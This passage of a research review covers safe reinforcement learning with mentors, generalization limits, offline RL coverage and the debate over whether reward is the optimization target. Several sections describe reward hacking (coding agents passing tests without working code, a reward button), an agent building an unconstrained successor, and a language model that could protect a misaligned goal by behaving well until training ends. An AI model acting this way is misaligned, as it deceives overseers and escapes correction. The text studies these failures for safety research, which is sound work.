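Survival is rarely an agent's only goal, and its actions usually affect which situations it meets next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) therefore extends the result to worlds with infinitely many states, permanent consequences and no resets. It closes the loophole in Mentee's guarantee by comparing the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor would reach a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the agent ends up in one that gives 0, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1.

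The proof has three steps. The first turns a learner that needs the right answer after every step into one that needs it only occasionally. The second adds a rule to ask for help in unfamiliar states, which keeps the total risk of catastrophe low. The third shows that an algorithm whose total risk is low enough under any definition of catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

To see why, suppose catastrophe means ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone, and the agent's choices have at most a 1% chance in total of causing it. The agent's expected reward is then at most about 0.01 lower than the mentor's at any step, or 100 lower over 10,000 steps. If that chance shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer, so does the average loss per step.

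In this theorem, regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Without those factors, an agent with n = 1 asks at 10% of steps in a task of 10,000 steps. To reach the same rate, the task must have 10^22 steps when n = 10 and 10^202 when n = 100. The required length grows this quickly because the mentor has to demonstrate what to do throughout the space of possible states, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with n.

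Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n, the number of dimensions, is large. Their agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and they expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent doesn't need a true model of its world, but if that world has many dimensions, the guarantee still allows it to ask for help almost all the time over any realistic period.

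### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen return to Bayesian agents with a simpler form of pessimism. Their agent resembles AIXI, with a prior over all computable environments. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers worlds where a reward can be −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new, so the design is called Golden Handcuffs.

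At each step t, one of three things happens.

- If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor acts for that step.
- With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from it.
- Otherwise, the agent's optimizing policy acts, which means that the agent follows the plan with the highest expected value.

The first rule works as an alarm. Permanent rewards of −L have a value of −L, and no other future is worth more than 1. If L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of the bad outcome is enough to bring the expected value down to −1.

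The safety result covers events that a short program can detect from the history. Suppose a K-bit program can detect that the robot has just stepped off the cliff. For every world the agent considers, there is a copy that behaves identically until this happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Describing the copy takes about K bits more, plus a constant C, so its weight is about 2^−(K+C) times the original's. As long as nobody steps off, no observation can distinguish the two. If L is at least 2^(K+C), this small weight is enough to set off the alarm, so the optimizing policy never triggers the event before a mentor has.

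This guarantee holds from the first step, and designers don't have to list the events it covers. The argument uses the same kind of threat as the dogmatic prior, which trapped AIXI in a poor policy by making every deviation look disastrous. Golden Handcuffs uses the threat to keep the agent from recklessly trying new things, and relies on mentors for the exploration that the threat would otherwise suppress.

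Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how often the agent falls short of its best mentor. For any ε > 0, the number of steps among the first T at which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). This comparison again starts from the agent's current position, so ruling out traps depends on the safety result, which covers only traps that a short program can describe.

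Strengthening the safety guarantee weakens the reward guarantee, because safety requires a large L and the bound on lost reward grows with L². Suppose there is one mentor, γ = 0.99, and the true world has a prior weight of 2^−1000. With L = 1,000, the bound is informative only after about 2×10^28 steps, yet this L can cover only events that a program of fewer than ten bits can recognize. For events of 100 bits, L must be at least 2^100, even if C is zero, and the bound becomes informative after about 10^191 steps. These are upper bounds, so the agent may do much better.

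The schedule for learning from mentors also tapers slowly. With γ = 0.99, around step one million, each handover lasts about 230 steps and the chance of starting one is 1% per step, so the mentors are in control about 70% of the time. Their share falls to about 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If an achievement requires superhuman skill and a short program can recognize it, the agent won't reach it, because no mentor has done so. Even "it is now step one million" is a simple new event, so with a large enough L the agent hands over control at some ordinary moments. No program can run the agent exactly. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

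### What each method needs

The bounds are all relative to what the mentor knows, but the methods ask for different things from the mentor and the designer.

| Method | What the mentor must know | Is realizability assumed? | Can the agent surpass the mentor? | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | How to avoid every trap, and sometimes the best action | Yes, for the world and the mentor, in a finite list | Yes | Explicit for a given discount factor |
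| Mentee | How to explore safely | Yes, for the world and the mentor | Yes | Asymptotic for reward, none for overall safety |
| Pessimistic agent | How to avoid the events that matter | Yes, for the world | Yes | Asymptotic for reward, explicit for safety |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations (2024 and 2025) | A safe action for every input, and a rewarding one in the 2025 version | Only for the mentor's policy | Not by design, since it imitates the mentor | Explicit rates |
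| Golden Handcuffs | How to avoid the events that matter | Yes, for the world | Yes, but not through simple new events | Explicit rate for reward, safety at every step |

### When the mentor is out of its depth

In each design, the mentor provides the experience that the agent lacks. If the agent reaches a situation that no mentor has met either, asking for help only gives the mentor the same problem. The agent may also have created the situation itself. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot in a steep dive needs to know how to recover from it, not just how to avoid one. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result requires that mentors never cause the bad event, even from situations that other policies created, and they accept that researchers still need to study how feasible this is.

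Mentors are also expensive, so developers might replace them with a model that predicts what they would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that earn reward but are penalized for straying from such a model. The penalty is the relative entropy between the agent's choices and the model's predictions, and developers of leading language models use a similar one. The paper shows that if the model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

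The imitation's uncertainty can make the penalty too weak. Suppose the mentor would never take some action in a new situation. The penalty for taking it would be infinite if it were measured against the mentor itself. But an imitation that has no data about the situation might give the action a probability of 1%. The penalty for always taking it would then be only 6.6 bits, which a high reward can outweigh. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found evidence that their theory is relevant in practice when they trained a language model this way, although models in 2024 were too weak to show the exact failure. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that doubt about whether the mentor would take an action counts against it.

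A mentor's mistake can do more harm if an agent learns from it and repeats it. Suppose a surgeon mentoring the agent takes a shortcut that kills one patient in ten, and this time the patient survives. Kosoy's agent assumes that its mentor never takes such risks, so it rules out every hypothesis in which the shortcut is that dangerous. It then treats the shortcut as safe and may use it thousands of times. In the discussion mentioned above, Kosoy describes a later version that allows for a small probability that the mentor causes lasting harm.

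Golden Handcuffs tolerates mentors' mistakes only if L is larger than the minimum, 2^(K+C). At the minimum, the guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so one mistake by a mentor ends the protection. If L is 1,000 times larger, the optimizing policy can't trigger the event until it has happened 36 times. But a larger L also makes the agent hand over control more often and weakens the bound on lost reward.

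The methods based on familiarity depend on how the agent measures distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays showing a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that measures distance by size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. The agent needs a perfect measure of how far the present case is from earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know the right description of the world. Plaut and colleagues compare such a measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

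An imperfect detector brings back the compounding risk. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations and its detector misses 1% of them. The agent then acts without help in 100 of them. If each of these choices has a 10% chance of being fatal, the agent's chance of survival is about 0.003%. Its random questions may not reveal the flaw in time, because it asks them with a fixed probability that is set lower for longer tasks.

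## When can a learner be right about situations it has never met?

An agent with a mentor can ask for help in unfamiliar situations, but a learner without one has to judge them alone by extending what it already knows. The standard results on generalization cover only the easiest version of this task.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a learner that predicts from colour and softness whether a mango at a market is good. The theory assumes that the mangoes it trained on and the ones it will judge are independent draws from the same distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, a classifier's error rate on n sample mangoes then differs from its true error rate by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 mangoes and 95% probability, this is 1.4 percentage points. If the learner picks the best of a million classifiers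 after seeing the data, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, which raises it to 3 points.

This is a finite-time guarantee, and it covers mangoes the learner has never seen, but it limits only the average error at that market. If one mango in a thousand belongs to a variety that is ripe when green, a classifier can be wrong about all of them and add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. The guarantee doesn't apply at another market where half the mangoes are of that variety, and there the same flaw adds 50 percentage points.

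### What the data alone imply

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to rule out any knowledge of unseen cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and disliked them all. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which gives four possible combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one combination, about one kind in two combinations, and about neither in the last. Its average error is therefore 1/2, the same as for guessing. The theorems extend this result to any number of cases. If all possible worlds are given equal weight, no learner does better than chance, on average, on cases it hasn't seen.

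This conclusion depends entirely on the equal weights, which amount to assuming that past examples are never evidence about new ones. After any number of bad bowls, the next kind would still be as likely to be tasty as not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption, and that critics can reject it without first proving a different one.

For any rule that turns data into predictions, there is some world where it does badly and another rule does well. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as a measure of how well its bias matches the problems it faces.

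Neural networks are biased toward simple functions, and this bias often matches the function they are trained to learn. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks on functions of seven yes/no features. There are 128 possible inputs, and the networks trained on the right answers for 64 of them. About 2×10^19 functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did well if the target function was simple, meaning that its table of answers could be compressed a lot, and poorly if it was very complex. When the researchers weakened the bias by changing the spread of the networks' initial weights, the networks did much worse on the simple targets.

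The same bias seems to suit real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that trained networks could compress the labels of many real datasets, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. Even networks designed for images did well on tables of non-image data, such as airline delays. A generalization bound can use this compressibility. If a network trained on a million examples compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 95% probability its true error rate is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error, however many parameters it has.

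Sterkenburg and colleagues object to treating simplicity as a general reason to trust a model. Simplicity depends on the choice of language, as it does for Solomonoff's learner, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single model to good generalization without a further assumption. Bounds based on compression are tight only if the models that fit the data are also compressible in the chosen language. The success of neural networks is good evidence that this is often true for the problems people have tried, but it could fail for others.

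A preference for simplicity also gives less support to predictions when the missing cases differ systematically from the rest. Suppose all 64 training inputs had the first feature switched off. Two short rules would then fit the data equally well: "copy the second feature" and "copy the second feature, but reverse it when the first is on". A learner that prefers the shorter rule has no evidence for its choice, and it will be wrong about all 64 remaining inputs if the other rule is true.

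### Learning from records

A similar problem arises whenever an agent learns from records of what others did. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent chooses a policy from fixed data, without trying any actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this is necessary in medicine and education because no simulator is accurate enough and free experimentation could harm people. The new policy will lead to different situations from the old one, so the situations the agent meets will not have the same distribution as those in the records.

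The most direct remedy is to weight each recorded history by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose doctors chose between two treatments by flipping a coin at each of 50 visits, and the new policy always gives the first treatment. Then only one history in 2^50, or about 10^15, has any weight. With unlimited records, the estimate still converges to the right value. Jiang and Xie use this case to show that asymptotic results can mislead in reinforcement learning by hiding a factor that grows exponentially with the number of visits.

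A learner can avoid this factor if it knows the patient's state at each visit. Each visit then gives evidence about every policy that would choose the same treatment in that state, whatever happened at earlier visits. The records therefore need to cover states and treatments instead of whole histories.

The concentrability coefficient measures how well the records cover the state-action pairs that policies could produce. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) divide the probability that a policy produces a given pair at a given time step by that pair's share of the records. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio across all policies, time steps and pairs. If 0.1% of the records show a severely ill patient receiving drug B, and some policy would produce that combination 20% of the time, the coefficient is at least 200. If none of the records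 show that combination, the coefficient is infinite.

In a large world, the coefficient can be huge however well people collect the data. Suppose an agent can steer to any of a million states and choose any of ten actions there. At least one of the ten million state-action pairs makes up no more than a ten-millionth of the records, so a policy that always goes to that pair gives a ratio of at least ten million. The coefficient can be much smaller if the agent has little control over which state it reaches, as when most differences between states are random noise.

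Even when the coefficient is small, the number of records a learner needs can grow with the number of states. Foster and colleagues constructed worlds with two actions and a coefficient of at most 16, in which the learner has to choose between only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for any given policy. This is a very strong form of realizability. Yet any method needs on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, to avoid losing a fixed fraction of the maximum reward. For 10^30 states, that is about 10^10 records, ignoring a constant factor. The records include states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter.

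If the records come from policies that someone followed, the lower bound on the number of records needed is, up to a constant, the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C is the limit on the coefficient. With γ = 0.99, the last is about 10^30. So a learner with the right value function on its list can still need exponentially many records if the world is large enough and the coefficient high enough.

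Methods that avoid these bounds usually rely on a stronger assumption, called completeness. A list is complete if updating any candidate value function on it produces a function that is also on the list. The update adds the next reward to the candidate's discounted value for the next state, assuming the best next action. With completeness, the number of records needed depends on the coefficient and the size of the list, but not on S. However, adding a single function to a complete list can make it incomplete.

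### Covering one good policy

The coefficient sets such a strict requirement because it applies to every policy, including terrible ones. A learner that only needs to find a good policy can ignore most of them, provided it treats its estimates as unreliable where the records contain little data.

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 records of a standard drug, which cured 60% of patients, and one record for each of 1,000 experimental drugs, which all have a true cure rate of 30%. About 300 of the experimental drugs cured their only patient. A learner that picks the drug with the highest average will choose one of those 300, which will cure 30% of future patients rather than the 100% in its record. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence for all drugs at once, the margin is 2.3 points for the standard drug and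 more than 100 points for each experimental drug, so the pessimistic learner picks the standard drug.

*A Tutorial* (2025) describes the general method in the same way: it lowers the estimated value of state-action pairs that the data cover poorly, which keeps the agent close to what the data cover well. The guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy. In the clinic, the coefficient for all policies is 11,000, because each experimental drug makes up one record in 11,000. The coefficient for the policy of always giving the standard drug is 1.1. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), theorists have gradually stopped requiring coverage of all policies and now require coverage of a single good one. They have also settled, according to the same paper, how many records a learner needs if it uses them to build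 a model of the world.

Pessimism makes the learner about as good as the best policy that the records cover well. If an experimental drug that the records don't cover well would cure 95% of patients, the learner will not find it. Pessimism also doesn't help if every available policy leads to situations outside the records. A mentor can supply the missing coverage, but without a mentor the learner needs some substitute for that coverage.

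### Structure in place of experience

Sometimes a few observations determine the answer in every situation. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of two features, with unknown weights. The learner observes an outcome of 3 for the features (1, 0) and 5 for (1, 1). The weights must be 3 and 2, so the outcome for (10, 20) is 70, although the learner has seen nothing like it.

If the two observations had been 5 for (1, 1) and 10 for (2, 2), the learner would know only that the weights sum to 5. It could still predict 35 for (7, 7), but the outcome for (1, 0) could be anything, even after a million more observations with equal features. The data therefore need to vary in every relevant direction, but new cases can be very far away as long as they lie in a direction that the data cover.

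The assumption is that the same weights apply everywhere, including in situations nobody has observed. Small errors also grow with distance from the observations. If each of the first two observations can be off by 0.1, the prediction for (10, 20) can be off by 3.

Linearity guarantees less when consequences are delayed. Foster and colleagues mention a 2020 result by Amortila and colleagues in which even infinitely many records that cover every feature do not determine the best policy in a world of two states. A version without choices illustrates the problem. An agent in one room gets no reward and moves to a second room, where it gets the same unknown reward at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the first room is 0.9 times the value of the second, so a single feature (0.9 for the first room and 1 for the second) with a single weight describes both. But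 if all the records come from the first room, they are consistent with any weight, because they show only that the room gives no reward and leads to the second.

Additive structure can also let a learner predict situations it has never met. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 160 without treatment, 150 with drug A and 145 with drug B. If the effects add up, it will be 135 with both. Likewise, if there are 1,000 drugs of one type and 1,000 of another, the results for 1,999 pairs determine the results for all million, provided that those pairs link every drug to every other through shared drugs. If the data fall into two groups with no drug in common, the learner cannot predict the result for any pair with one drug from each group.

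This assumes the drugs don't interact. Two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and no amount of data on each one alone can rule this out.

Compositional structure, in which the whole depends on its parts and how they are combined, is more general. For example, the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and grammar. A learner that knows the parts and the rules for combining them can handle new combinations. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) derives sufficient conditions for this. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects these conditions with similar requirements in other work, such as connected data and enough diversity. Under these requirements, the data must cover every part but doesn't have to cover every combination.

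### Cause and effect

A learner that knows what causes what can predict what would happen under a policy that nobody has followed. Suppose a hospital has treated 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill.

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Not given the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 900 | 30% | 100 | 60% |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 1% | 900 | 2% |

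Overall, 27% of the patients who got the drug died, compared with 8% of the others. A learner that only looks for patterns would correctly predict that the next patient on the drug has a high risk of death. But if the hospital stopped using the drug on the learner's advice, the death rate would rise to 31%. Giving the drug to everyone would lower the rate to 15.5%.

This prediction assumes that nothing except severity influences both who gets the drug and who dies, that the drug will work as before when the hospital changes its policy, and that the records contain patients of each severity with and without the drug. The last assumption means that some coverage is still necessary.

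Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that if an agent's regret stays low under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that their proof requires low regret in the worst case and an agent that does not randomize. Nayebi's own theorem needs only low average regret and allows randomizing.

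The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. In each test, the agent first bets on whether a certain action in a certain state will lead to a given next state more than k times in n attempts, or at most k times. It then has to make the attempts. Suppose the action opens a door with probability 0.7, and n is 100. A competent agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 69 and on "at most k" from 70 on. An observer can infer from these bets that the agent puts the probability at about 0.7. An agent with no information about the door would switch at the wrong point and lose many bets.

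With n = 10,000 and an average regret of 1% of the achievable success rate, the average error in the probabilities inferred from the agent's bets is at most about 0.03, ignoring a small extra term. This average is over all combinations of state, action and next state.

That error is small for a door but large for a world with many states. The probabilities of all possible next states sum to 1, so with S states they average 1/S, and guessing zero for all of them gives an average error of only 1/S. Nayebi's bound can improve on that guess only if the agent's average regret is below 1/S. With a million states, that means below one in a million. An agent with higher regret could still have a good model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

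Nayebi also assumes ergodicity, which excludes traps. Nayebi proves that an agent that cannot see the full state can achieve low average regret only if it remembers enough of the past to tell apart histories that require different predictions. If the tests come from several regimes, the agent's internal state must also reflect which regime it is in.

The theorems do not require the agent to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a hidden toss of a fair coin determines which of two buttons will light a lamp. In the first world, both buttons work only on heads. In the second, the left button works only on heads and the right one only on tails. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both worlds, so no experiment that presses one button per toss can distinguish them. But when the left button lights the lamp, the right one would also have lit it in the first world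 but not in the second.

These results show that an agent that does well on tests of every transition must have a model of every transition. This is no evidence that an agent tested on a small part of the world has a correct model of the rest. To apply the theorem to unfamiliar situations, someone would first have to show that the agent does well in them.

### Coverage in language models

Two papers from 2025, both originally titled *The Coverage Principle*, study what language models can do beyond their training examples. "Coverage" means something different in each.

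In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on made-up two-step tasks. The first step turns two symbols into a hidden third, and the second combines this with another symbol to give the answer. Both steps use random tables, so the models cannot use outside knowledge.

If two pairs of symbols always give the same answer in the same context, a learner can infer that they are interchangeable and substitute one for the other in new contexts. An input is covered if such substitutions connect it to a training example. The strength of the evidence is measured by k, the number of shared contexts in which the two pairs gave the same answer. With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, the models learned inputs with high k much faster than inputs with low k. On inputs that were not covered, their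 accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, which is chance, however long they trained.

The models fail outside the coverage because each input there depends on a random table entry that never affected any training example, so no learner could guess it. This is the no-free-lunch theorem on a small scale. The results inside the coverage are more informative, because the data contained all the necessary information. With 5,000 examples, every test input that combined familiar steps had some support in the training data, but the models needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of these inputs right.

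Chang and colleagues proved that the number of examples a learner of this kind needs grows like n^c, where n is the number of symbols and c is between 2 and 2.5. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as much data. The exponent stayed the same as they scaled the models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For tasks with three steps, training the models to write out the intermediate results lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

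Another task used the same symbol in both steps. On this task, the models failed to learn a single representation of the hidden symbol and did not fully generalize, even when the training data contained nearly every combination. Writing out the intermediate result helped but did not solve the problem. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) cites earlier findings that compositional representations do not necessarily lead to compositional behaviour, so a model can represent the parts correctly and still not use them.

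Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask instead whether a model gives good responses enough probability for someone to find them. Suppose a user draws N responses and keeps the best. Coverage here is the share of responses, drawn from the training distribution, to which the model gives less than 1/N of their probability in that distribution, so lower is better. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a low share is necessary and sufficient for this method to work.

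Average log loss, the usual measure of a model's training, is a poor guide to coverage. The excess loss for a whole response tends to grow with its length. If the excess is 5 natural units, a bound based on it guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% only after about e^50, or 5×10^21, draws. But training can produce good coverage long before the loss is low. Suppose one response in a thousand has a certain form, and the training set contains 500 responses. There is a 61% chance that none of them has this form, in which case a model that matches the observed frequencies gives the form zero probability. The model's expected log loss is then infinite, even though it leaves only 0.1% of responses uncovered.

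In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss of trained models grew in proportion to the length of the task, while their coverage hardly depended on it. Loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the version with the lowest loss could have worse coverage than another version.

The theorem assumes realizability and a training distribution that already contains good responses to the task. Its measure of coverage is an average, so, like log loss, it does not weight errors by their consequences. The 0.1% of responses that a model misses may include the right one for a rare emergency.

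Neither paper implies that a model must fail at a problem unlike any in its training data. Models of late 2026 have settled mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so their training data can't have contained the solutions. They succeeded probably partly because a new proof can consist of familiar kinds of steps. A model that can check each step before going on can also find a long proof without exponentially many attempts, like the agent at the combination lock that can see its progress. Mathematics also has regularities that random tables lack. Chang and colleagues list two that could help a learner generalize beyond coverage as they define it: general properties of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, and the use of the same operation in different places.

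### Do goals extend as far as competence?

An agent that can act effectively in new situations may still pursue the wrong thing there. Suppose developers reward a coding agent when its program passes the tests, and every program that passes in training also works. The features "passes the tests" and "works" are then always equal in training, like the two features in (1, 1) and (2, 2). The rewards determine the sum of the weights on these features, but not how the agent should split that sum between them. An agent that puts all the weight on passing the tests behaves the same as one that puts it all on working programs, until it meets a program that passes but doesn't work.

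The agent's picture of the world has a similar gap at first, but experience can close it. When a program that passed the tests crashes, the agent can observe the crash and improve its predictions. But the crash does not show which of the two features its developers wanted it to care about. They would have to tell it, and even then, an agent that already cares only about the tests has no reason of its own to change. In unfamiliar situations, an agent is therefore more likely to become competent than to pursue the intended goals, because it can correct false predictions through observation, without anyone's help.

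The agent in Nayebi's theorem receives a goal as part of its input, and the model it must have can serve any goal. Good performance in many situations is therefore evidence that the agent understands them, but not evidence that its own goal is the intended one.

There are also reasons to expect goals to extend well to new situations. The intended goal may be simpler than its rivals, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour it. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of text about what people want, so they have plenty of data for representing what their developers intend. But a model can represent an intention without acting on it, and "pass the tests" is also a simple goal. UK AISI considers it an open question under what conditions networks that appear aligned in training stop behaving that way in new situations, for example by reverting to proxy goals.

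A single correctly rewarded example of a program that passes the tests but doesn't work would determine the weights if there were only two features. If 1,000 features had always varied together, the developers would need 999 correctly rewarded examples to separate them, and would have to know which features to separate.

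## Does convergence in training tell us what a model will pursue?

One argument is that reinforcement learning provably converges to policies that earn as much reward as possible, so a capable agent with enough training will pursue reward itself, even where that conflicts with the task its designers intended.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns an average reward of 0.1 per step for putting away rubbish. A button 200 steps away gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the robot presses it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, cleaning forever is worth 10, while walking to the button and pressing it forever is worth 0.99^200 × 100, or about 13.4. The optimal policy is therefore to leave the rubbish and press the button.

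The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejected this argument in 2022. Turner doesn't deny that a policy like pressing the button can be optimal, but doubts that realistic training will produce a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. An agent can earn a lot of reward without being a reward optimizer in this sense.

### The button that nobody presses

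The convergence theorems require an agent that tries everything. Turner gives the example of extremely rewarding drugs on the other side of the world. A learner that met the theorems' conditions would eventually value the journey so highly that it would set off. People aren't forced to do this, because nothing makes them try the drugs in the first place. Turner adds that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so real agents will not explore that way. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents "even in spirit".

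Likewise, if the robot is trained with Q-learning and never presses the button, it never learns what reward that gives. Policy gradient methods, the main subject of Turner's essay, also learn only from what the agent does. If the robot has a one in a billion chance of pressing the button at each step, it has a 0.1% chance of ever pressing it in a million steps of training.

Turner also argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the action, and that these are usually about the world. For example, someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to remember that the pizza shop is nearby. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the person already had them and they helped cause the action. A robot that cleans a blue room could in principle learn to clean for the sake of blue walls. Nobody expects that, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to clean for the sake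 of reward.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't ensure that they will pursue reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

In 2025 Turner conceded part of the argument. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a huge amount of human text, so it can think about rewards from the beginning. Turner had not understood this in 2022, and now accepts that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts, though whether it does is an empirical question.

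The concession also weakens the point about exploration. A model that has read about the button doesn't have to find it by accident, so the chance that it presses the button may be far higher than one in a billion.

### Does the optimum matter if training never reaches it?

In an earlier online debate, Turner had defended the study of optimal policies because behaviour at the optimum is easier to analyse than behaviour just short of it. Turner also argued that if a proposed system would be unsafe at the optimum but safe on realistic training paths, its designers should have a strong explanation of why training stays on those paths. Turner used chess as a comparison. A beginner can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a game, but can safely predict that he won't allow a checkmate in two moves.

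Turner's opponent replied that almost none of the interesting theorems hold once a neural network replaces the table, and that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Like a cheat sheet, an optimal table contains every answer but no skill. A human who reproduced optimally would probably be born with enormous knowledge, but knowing that doesn't help predict what people do. Turner later agreed and said that not listening had been a serious error.

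In the chess comparison, Kasparov avoids the checkmate because he wants to win, but a robot that cares only about clean floors loses nothing it cares about when it ignores the button. The comparison can help predict what a reward-seeking agent will do, but it can't show that training produces one.

Turner's old demand for an explanation is still reasonable because it doesn't depend on the theorems. One explanation, given in the 2022 essay, is that the agent never tries the button. A developer who relies on this explanation has to check that it is true of their system, and the 2025 concession makes that harder.

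### Agents that plan and agents that protect their goals

Planning agents are a harder case for Turner. Suppose the robot uses a learned model to predict each plan's total reward and follows the plan with the highest prediction. If it reads in a manual how much reward the button gives, it will predict 13.4 for the button and 10 for cleaning, so it will go to the button without ever having pressed it.

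AIXI plans in this way. Turner accepts that it would maximize reward but doubts that any real training process approaches it. He suspects that the deciding factor is how much of an agent's computation is used to search through plans while it runs. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, an online question about Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. The post asks for finite-time results that would settle the matter, or an argument that the infinite limit reasonably approximates real training.

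A network that starts without a planner might also learn to plan during training. One critic of Turner's essay argued that, in a system that understands the world well, "select the actions I expect to lead to reward" will tend to outperform "try to complete the task", so training should favour the first strategy over time. It has the advantage when the grader, the process that scores the agent's work, makes a mistake.

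Even rare grading mistakes could let caring about reward overtake caring about the task. In a simplified model, each round of training multiplies a motivation's influence by e^r, where r is the average reward it earns. Suppose caring about the task earns 0.99, because the grader wrongly rejects one good result in a hundred, while caring about reward earns 1. If caring about reward starts out a million times weaker, it catches up after about 1,400 rounds. With a perfect grader, it would stay a million times weaker forever. The critic considered a perfect match between reward and task an extremely strong condition.

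An agent might also resist this pressure. If it comes to care about clean floors early in training, and later understands how training works, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it want to press again. Turner expects it to stay away from the button for the same reason people avoid addictive drugs. The agent's choice would then be another way for the theorems' condition on exploration to fail.

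Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. In their examples, the model seems to regard the goals it is protecting as the ones its developers intended. But a model with a misaligned goal could use the same reasoning to protect that goal by behaving well until training ends. The safety of an agent that avoids changes to its goals therefore depends on which goals it has when it starts doing so.

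### Many goals with the same score

Even full convergence would not determine what an agent pursues, because several goals can earn the maximum reward in training. The coding agent's programs always worked when they passed the tests, so it could have earned that reward by aiming either to write working programs or to pass the tests.

In the best-known demonstration, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it. Running right and seeking the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward from a million more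 levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them.

The CoinRun result supports Turner's claim that training can instil something that merely accompanies reward. An agent that cared about reward, and knew where it came from, would have gone for the coin. But the result shouldn't reassure developers, because the agent didn't learn the intended goal either. The agent was also a small network trained from scratch, with no text from which it could have learned what a reward is.

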